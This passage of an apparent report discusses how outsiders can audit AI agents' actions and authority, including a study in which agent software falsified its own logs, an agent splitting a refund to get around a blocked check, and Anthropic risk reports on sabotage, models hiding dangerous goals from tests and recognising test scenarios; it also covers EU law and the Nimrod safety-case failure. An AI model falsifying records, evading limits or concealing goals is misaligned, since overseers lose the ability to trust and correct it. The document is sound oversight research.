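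If the policy requires a person to approve each email and its recipient, a record kept independently of the agent's software must show an approval for that recipient. The software's own confirmation is not enough, because the software could have written it whether or not anyone approved the email. The independent record must also name the recipient, because the person may have approved sending the email to someone else.

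**An outsider needs evidence that a log is complete as well as unaltered.** Firms often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous one, so anyone who later alters an entry breaks the chain. But this only protects entries that were written, and the chain is valid whether or not an email was left out of the log.

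Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. An outsider can contradict a claim with one improper email and a complete log of grants, but supporting it requires independent records that would have exposed any violation. Even meeting all three conditions does not guarantee support. For instance, the gateway does not help if the agent can send email another way.

The result depends heavily on who counts as independent. In the email case, the authorisation server and the gateway belong to other teams at the same firm. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but an insurer or a court might not trust the firm as a whole. An individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, calls for evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

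### How reliable agents' logs are in practice

Zhao did not test the method, but another 2026 study examined the problem it addresses. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 16 software frameworks that run AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. Three keep a log to which entries can only be added, but the framework writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log.

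Dai and colleagues gave a programming agent's software a hash chain and made the software falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept by a separate program outside the agent's software, exposed the falsification each time.

Logs can also omit events when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several together, the software rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs looked complete but had gaps of this kind or a similar one.

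Comparing a record with a second, outside log is a much more reliable way to detect alterations than reading the record carefully. The study included 115 altered records, each with one small change, and three people read each of them. By majority vote, the readers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI model caught 49% with few false alarms, while another caught 85% but also suspected 42% of the unaltered records. A mechanical comparison with the outside log, tested on a fresh set of runs with the rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

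The runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method relies on an honest operator for the outside log. Dai and colleagues partly checked that log against the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched. In a harder case, the software sent the model the same false report that it wrote in its own log, that a failed test had passed. The record of messages to and from the model then contained the false report too, but a record of the programs that had actually run exposed it in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the retailer, this suggests that the most useful second record is one made where money is transferred.

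### Rewriting the retailer's claim

The retailer tells its insurer that "a person approves every refund above £200". The table turns this into an auditable claim. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 2. If the agent's refunds on one order come to more than £200, a signed-in member of staff must first approve the order number, the total and the account to be paid. |
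| Actions and period | All refunds that the agent issued from 1 to 28 February 2026. |
| Records and writers | Payment statement, written by the outside company that makes the payments. Approval log, written by the software that holds large refunds for staff, which the IT team runs and the agent cannot change. Agent log, written by the agent's software. |
| Contradicted if | The payment statement shows more than £200 paid on an order, and a complete approval log has no earlier approval that matches. |
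| Supported if | The payment statement is complete for February, and every order above £200 has a matching approval. |
| Undecidable | In all other cases. The auditor names the missing record. |
| Out of reach | Whether the member of staff read the request before approving it. |

The payment company meets the coverage condition well. Every refund to a customer goes through it, and it does not work for the agent's team. However, the agent and the staff must use separate credentials, or the auditor will be unable to tell the agent's refunds from the staff's, as with the fourth email in state E.

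Suppose the statement lists 300 orders on which the agent paid out more than £200, and the approval log matches 299 of them. On the remaining order, the agent paid two refunds of £150 an hour apart. The retailer's original claim is arguably still true, because neither refund was above £200, but the auditable claim is contradicted, because the policy counts the total for each order. If the retailer could have chosen its interpretation after seeing these payments, it would have been tempted to count each refund separately.

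The agent's log is still useful because the other two records cover only payments and approvals. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's work extends, gives the example of a record that shows an approved email but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked. From that record, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a retry that got around the policy. The insurer would want to know if the retailer's agent had first tried to pay £300 and split the sum only after the software stopped it.

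Surapani and colleagues suggest that few firms could pass an audit like this. They found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

### Following a rule and justifying it

Suppose the February audit finds a matching approval for every order above £200. Customers could still be taking £10,000 a month by falsely reporting missing parcels, in refunds of £200 or less that the rule lets the agent issue without approval. The audit would not reveal this flaw in the rule because it only checks whether the agent followed it.

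To check whether the limit was justified, the auditor needs the decision record, the safety argument and the evidence behind them. Parts of that argument can become auditable claims too, most importantly the claim that improper refunds cost no more than £2,500 in February. The policy would be the retailer's definition of "improper", and the records would come from staff who reinvestigate a random sample of requests without knowing what the agent decided.

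This claim takes much more work to check. The retailer can tolerate at most 12 improper refunds of £200. To be 95% confident that February's 10,000 requests led to no more than that, the staff would have to investigate over 2,000 of them and find no improper refunds. They would also have to recognise convincing lies. Zhao's verdicts do not cover sampling, so the retailer and the auditor would need to agree on their own rule.

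The test report needs similar care. Zhao recommends comparing any evaluation result with a trivial baseline, and gives an example from a benchmark for detecting agents with more permissions than they need. On a scale from 0 to 1, a set of detection rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The retailer's headline result of no improper refunds in 3,000 tests has the same weakness, because an agent that refused every customer would achieve it too. The auditor should ask how many genuine refund requests the agent paid.

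An outsider can check that an accountable person chose £2,500 a month as the amount to tolerate, and what that person knew at the time, and can then disagree with the choice. No record can establish that the amount is right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on records for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring or certain regulated products. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk.

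- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider must write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Its contents include the main design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

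An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Zhao points out that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A provider could apparently comply with a log that only its own software writes. A log of approvals is also no evidence that the overseers understood the system or resisted automation bias, which is the aim of Article 14.

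Article 11 comes closer to requiring a written rationale, but it covers the provider's design choices, and the firm that deploys an agent usually decides how much authority to give it. The documentation is also for regulators, so a customer or an insurer may never see it.

### What the draft standards ask for

NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is voluntary and provides templates only for datasets and models. It leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices at that level less mature. The retailer's £200 cap and approval step are part of the system around the model, so neither template has a place for them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had objected to this exclusion, arguing that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact,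 according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

Other American guidance covers agents directly but gives less detail about records. In a concept paper, NIST (2026) asks how organisations should audit agents and prevent people from later denying what an agent did, but sets no requirements. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) includes collecting and retaining evidence among ten voluntary practices, which are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

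The IETF drafts are more specific. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires tamper-evident logs that let people reconstruct what an agent did and under whose authority. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server. This distinction decided state C. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026.

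Zhao found two gaps in the working group's draft. The minimum log entry includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. The retailer's log could therefore show a refund but not its amount, so nobody could use it to check a £200 limit. The draft also leaves each organisation to write its own policies and compliance criteria. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means a firm can follow the draft without having any auditable claims.

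*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual IETF draft, comes closer to what an outsider needs. It describes an auditing service, separate from the agent, that collects records from the user, the agent and the outside services the agent calls. Those services record each request as they received it, so their records don't rely on the agent's report. In one example, a traveller asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Linked records would show which agent went wrong. The design does not help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

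The draft also includes a record of each change in an agent's authority, with the old and new permissions, the event that triggered the change and the person responsible. If the retailer raised its limit to £300, an auditor could learn from this record who raised it and when. The record has no field for the reason, so the retailer would again need to add a decision record number.

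## Who can challenge a grant, and what must follow

Suppose the insurer's auditor obtains every record and concludes that nothing justifies the £200 limit. The retailer could thank the auditor and carry on as before. Its grant would be inspectable but not *contestable*. A grant is contestable if someone can raise an objection that the grant's owner has to answer and that can change the decision. This requires four things:

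- **Standing:** the challenger is entitled to object.
- **Access:** the challenger can see the reasons and enough of the evidence to dispute them.
- **A duty to answer:** a named person has to reply, with reasons, by a set date.
- **Power:** someone other than the grant's owner can change or withdraw the grant if the answer is poor.

A firm that publishes its rationale has provided only access.

### Four possible challengers

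The table shows how four people could challenge the refund limit. In this example, the retailer has written its decision record and safety argument but has no rules about objections.

| Challenger | Standing | Access | Duty to answer | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finance manager at the retailer | Only if it is part of the job | Full | None | None, unless a director steps in |
| The insurer's auditor | From the insurance contract | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract requires | Indirect: the insurer can raise its price or refuse cover |
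| A regulator | From the law | Can demand documents | Yes | Can impose orders or fines, if the law covers the matter |
| A customer whose £180 refund the agent paid to a thief | Only about that refund | Almost none | Only about that refund | A court can award money but will not lower the limit |

The finance manager knows the most but would probably have to take the objection to the head of customer operations, who set the limit and wants quick refunds. The customer is likely to discover a flaw first, by losing money to it, but can do the least about the limit. The retailer could fix many of these problems by letting any of the four object and asking its finance director to judge the answers.

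### Tracking an objection

GSN lets a reviewer attach an objection to the exact step in dispute, but a diagram cannot make anyone respond. For that, the retailer needs a list of objections with a name and a deadline beside each one. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step in dispute | G3.2: live requests are no harder to judge than the test cases. |
| Objection | Dishonest customers learn what the agent accepts, and the test cases include none who have. |
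| Raised by | The insurer's auditor, 2 March 2026. |
| Severity | High. G3, the claim about the rate of improper refunds, has no other support. |
| Who answers | The head of customer operations, by 16 March. |
| Who judges the answer | The finance director. |
| Until then | Staff approve every refund above £50. |

Suppose the head of customer operations replies that the finance team has found no improper refunds since the launch. The finance director rejects this because nobody has shown that the team can recognise an improper refund. The retailer then pays people to make 100 attempts to cheat the agent, and 30 succeed. If one live request in 100 is dishonest, the agent will make about 30 improper refunds a month, which could cost £6,000.

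The retailer therefore withdraws G3.2. Without it, G3 is no longer supported, and neither is the claim that the agent is acceptably safe with a £200 limit. With a £50 limit, 30 improper refunds would cost at most £1,500, so the retailer could build a new argument for the lower limit.

An objection that gets a good answer stays on the list with the answer beside it. If an objection raises a real but small doubt, the owner can accept that doubt in writing. Owners may use this option too readily, so the finance director should have to agree.

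The temporary £50 limit gives the owner a reason to reply quickly. Without it, anyone who wants to keep the grant would benefit from delay. But a careless or hostile challenger could disrupt the service just by objecting, so someone should first check that the objection is a defeater, meaning a specific doubt about a particular step, and not a general complaint about AI.

### Anthropic's risk reports as arguments

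Anthropic has published a series of reports that invite this kind of challenge, though they cover much broader authority than a refund limit. Anthropic's staff rely heavily on its Claude models for coding and other work, which the models sometimes do without a human operator. Millions of people outside the company use them too. Anthropic argues in the reports that the risk of a catastrophe from this use is low.

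In the pilot for the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether a deployed model might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and so contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published their report with an internal review and an external one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic (2025) showed both sets of reviewers the passages it withheld from the public and asked whether it was right to withhold them. METR (2025) obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

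Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. The fullest argument is about sabotage, and it depends on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
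3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do serious harm in the presence of the company's safeguards.

The second claim is weak without the third, because a model that could hide its goals would pass the tests whether or not it had any. Anthropic then applies the claims to eight *pathways* by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data.

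Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expands the argument to eight claims, some with numbered subclaims. One claim is that severe, general and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims each give a separate reason to consider such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the reasons being at least partly independent, which a challenger could dispute. Another claim, that Anthropic has considered enough threats, resembles the side-claim that a list of hazards is complete. A section on limitations records doubts about the argument, including that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes.

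The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, which also disclosed a long gap in the company's safeguards against biological weapons.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. This criticism only partly applies to Anthropic's reports, because they have a clear structure. But "somewhat unlikely" is hard to falsify, because the phrase does not specify what evidence would count against it.

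### METR's objections to the sabotage argument

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines the argument about Opus 4.6 claim by claim. For most claims, METR graded the reasoning and the information provided, then stated whether it agreed. It also graded each objection. A *significant* objection creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the main conclusion, while a *critical* objection probably would affect it.

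METR had no critical objections and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems in the reasoning for three of the four main claims. It was uncertain whether to believe the third main claim, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected that models could recognise these as tests, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. This doubt also weakened the case on three of the eight pathways, which relied on the same tests.

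Another objection was that the February 2026 report left out a condition from the 2025 pilot, where Anthropic's conclusion had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The condition was still relevant, because one of the report's eight pathways was sabotage inside other AI developers. METR wanted the condition restored because the argument about that pathway would be much weaker if it stopped being true. Someone who read only the February report could easily have missed the omission.

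METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then dropped two of its eight significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, although they might also arise in other stages of training. The objections to the third claim remained. METR published reviews of both versions and a list of what it had removed, so readers can see which objections led to changes.

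Anthropic answered other objections in private. METR wanted an explanation for a change in how often the model refused to help with safety research, and withdrew its objection after receiving one, but the public cannot judge that explanation. In another case, Anthropic said one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that the other experiments had undetected problems too.

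### The argument about automated research

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different section of the February report, about AI that automates scientific research. It judged that the section did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

The argument was short. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research fully, and it treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. It concluded that the risk was very low in every field. Because the model had outgrown most of the relevant tests, the main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises significant objections to each part of this argument:

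- **The evidence.** The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.
- **The step to low risk.** Even without full automation, AI could speed up research dangerously. For example, it might do all the engineering and experiments while people only choose the direction.
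- **The early sign.** Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would become dangerous before automated work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

The survey result also became weaker as METR looked into it. Anthropic had first reported that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. Five had originally given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic had contacted only those five to clarify. In its March review, METR understood that all five had then changed their answers. During the second review, it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. So 15 people had put the chance below 50%, 11 from the start and four after Anthropic contacted them, and one person's view was unclear.

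METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field since its release. Much of this reassuring evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A firm that gives an agent authority and then cites months without trouble has been right so far, but it has not shown that its original decision was well founded.

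Little of the argument seems to have changed immediately. METR removed one significant and one minor objection because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. The significant objections listed above remained.

By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, and the discussion had moved to how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR had raised this issue in May, although its review may not have caused the shift. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only a challenger with access to the private version could have exposed this difference. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"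 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Companies set the terms on which outsiders examine them, and these terms changed during 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
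|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's February reports | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Could veto the review or redact sensitive information |
| METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, October | Similar to an employee's | No veto; can redact information in narrow categories set in advance |
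| OpenAI's terms for four evaluators, November | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the October terms. Dmytro Sizov describes them in a Ukrainian article whose title translates as *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

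The older terms stayed in use for a time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. They publish independently, but OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter as much as its right to redact. METR's review of the automated research section took from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. A further delay of a few weeks can mean that an objection is published only after the grant it concerns is out of date.

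### Secrecy and open challenge

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because publishing it could help malicious actors and because some of it, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Similarly, if the retailer published the 30 attempts that fooled its agent, thieves would have a list of lies that work.

Whether secrecy undermines a challenge depends mostly on how much of the argument relies on the hidden evidence. Anthropic withheld five passages from the sabotage report. METR read them all, found that they had little influence on its conclusions, and judged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

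For the autumn assessment, by contrast, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check that evidence and has to trust METR's estimate.

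Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

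METR's record partly rebuts the charge about independence. While Anthropic still had a veto, METR told the public that a section of the company's report was inadequate. It also took no payment for the autumn assessment. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR now has standing and unusually good access, and Anthropic has often replied to it in detail, but METR cannot make the company withdraw a model or restrict its use. It relies on publicity, which is less effective when the company has redacted the evidence.

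A company could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing the whole structure of its argument and hiding only the contents of sensitive evidence. Readers would then see which claims depend on hidden evidence, who has checked that evidence, and which objections are unresolved. They could still challenge the reasoning, and they would know how much they were taking on trust.

### Regulators and the people an agent harms

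A regulator can have all four parts of contestability, but only within its legal remit. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They apply to developers such as Anthropic and would not normally cover a retailer's decision about refunds.

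Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to reach the result the complainant wants.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision affecting them on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's high-risk rules, so people probably cannot rely on it until those rules start to apply to these uses in December 2027.

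The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions if the person consents or a contract requires it, but the person can then insist on human involvement, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

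In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a better rule for secrecy than the ones AI companies have agreed with their evaluators, because the company does not make the final decision about what to withhold.

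These rights would probably do little for the customer whose £180 went to a thief. Refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a court might not consider £180 significant enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The customer could still demand the money under ordinary consumer law. But even a full explanation would cover only why the agent accepted the thief's claim, not why the retailer let it pay £180 without anyone's approval, since EU law lets affected people contest a decision about themselves but rarely the grant behind it.

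The retailer could make that connection itself, so the customer would not need to know that the safety argument exists. When a customer complains that the agent paid a thief, staff would settle the complaint and also check whether it casts doubt on a step in the argument. If it does, they would add it to the list of objections, and the head of customer operations would have to answer it by a set date.

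## How safety cases have failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, the aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War in 1982. The aircraft had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed about 18 months before the fire. A large defence company had done most of the work on it, and an independent adviser had signed that work off.

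Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

### How the Nimrod's safety case missed the fire

A pipe carrying hot air at around 400 degrees ran through a bay next to one of the aircraft's fuel tanks. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that fuel overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage, seeped into the bay and ignited on the pipe. If so, the valve and the pipe both worked as designed, and the danger came from having them so close together. Engineers had created that danger in stages, fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

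The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. An MOD project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups.

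At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld the number of hazards it had left unresolved. The MOD team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Many of the facts were wrong too. The comparison below comes from the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, or MASSC.

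| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A system to detect and suppress fires | No such system in that bay |
| Use of the hot pipe | Only while starting the engines | Routine use throughout the flight |
| Insulation on the hot-air pipes | Keeps the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps, bare sections and areas in poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight across the fleet by 2006 |

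Nimrod aircrew could have corrected the safety case's entry about the pipe, and maintenance crews could have corrected the leak rate. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. The most harmful error may have been the claim that the bay had a fire suppression system, because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire there.

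Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had lacked the permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time and the RAF had begun to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. There had also been warnings. One crew had ditched in the sea after a fire they could not put out, and in November 2004 part of the hot-air ducting burst on another Nimrod.

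Haddon-Cave is probably right that careful work would have exposed the fire risk, since people in the RAF already knew about the leaks and the overflowing valve. However, this supports studying an aircraft closely more than it supports writing up the results as an argument. It is also unclear whether the ministry would have paid for careful work. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had replaced airworthiness as the priority.

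### Twelve shortcomings and a proposed remedy

Haddon-Cave complained that the military had developed a culture of *paper safety*, in which documents declare a system safe without making it safer or finding out whether it is. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, repeated the twelve shortcomings he had found in military safety cases:

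- They are long and repetitive, partly to justify the authors' invoices.
- Their language is obscure.
- They give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- For old equipment, they consist largely of design paperwork from decades ago.
- Outside consultants write them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft.
- Operators and maintainers contribute little or nothing.
- They cost too much for the risks they deal with.
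- They describe an old aircraft as its designers intended it and ignore its age and wear.
- Authors write them to comply with a rule, in a mechanical format, and give the answer the customer wants.
- Auditors check the process and ignore the substance.
- Authors argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.
- Nobody uses them once they are complete.

He wanted to keep safety cases, and in the 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. The armed services or their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. They would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". An author would argue that the risks are under control and point out where they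 are not.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them. The military's manual still uses the old term. Changing the name was probably the least important part of the remedy, since people can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case. Writing safety cases in-house should do more to prevent factual errors, because the writers can talk to the people who use the aircraft. It would do less to correct the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the MOD's own staff shared that belief. A regulator that owns the document may also find it harder to challenge.

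The same problems have appeared elsewhere. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway companies relied on consultants for their safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. Pennington, who chaired an inquiry into a 2005 food poisoning outbreak in Wales, found similar problems in a butcher's hygiene plan. The plan gave physically impossible cooling times and omitted the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The inspectors who visited missed both problems.

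### Leveson's critique and the replies

The best-known critic of safety cases is probably Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, questioned the approach itself as well as the way people carry it out. Her main premises, as later writers report them, are:

1. **Safety is hard to demonstrate.** A system with a clean record may simply not have had its accident yet.
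2. **The task encourages confirmation bias.** People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't.
3. **The argument often comes too late.** Once engineers have finished a design, changing it is expensive, so the authors are under pressure to find reasons for accepting it.
4. **The document becomes the goal.** A company can satisfy the requirement by producing paperwork, whatever its effect on the system.
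5. **The record is poor.** Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates".

If these premises are true, a safety case could be worse than nothing, because it would give people false confidence.

Peter Wilkinson gives the fullest reply in a review also headed *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He helped develop the safety case system for Britain's offshore industry after the Piper Alpha disaster and later designed Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending his own work. He accepts that safety is hard to demonstrate but points out that this is also true of a system that follows prescriptive rules. He also rejects Leveson's suggestion that industry favours flexible regulation for commercial reasons, arguing that safety cases made companies take on more responsibility and were neither cheap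 nor easy.

Wilkinson's strongest point is that Leveson gave no source for her claim about accident rates. He says published North Sea data do not support her claim. However, the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case system began, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when it was introduced. The 75% fall in reportable accidents that Rushby describes covers a more useful period. But Wilkinson warns that injury rates among workers are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, and disasters are too rare to yield a reliable rate. Neither side has established how safety cases affected the risk of another disaster like Piper Alpha.

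Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He says this bias is why Britain and Australia rely on regulators to challenge each safety case rigorously, and he criticises her for paying too little attention to the regulators' role.

That answer puts a heavy burden on regulators. Wilkinson argues that offshore installations vary too much for detailed rules to work well, but this variety also forces a regulator to assess each argument afresh. Tim Kelly, who devised the six-step method for GSN, warned in 2008 that the skills to challenge a safety case are often missing even where the skills to write one are common. The reviewer of the Nimrod safety case did not read the reports, so the review provided little protection.

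Another answer is to make safety case authors challenge their own arguments as they write. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) adapts Kelly's method to do this. The author drafts one level of the argument as a proposal, looks for counter-arguments and evidence against it, and revises it to deal with them before starting the next level. An independent review follows later, and the author plans for future changes to the system.

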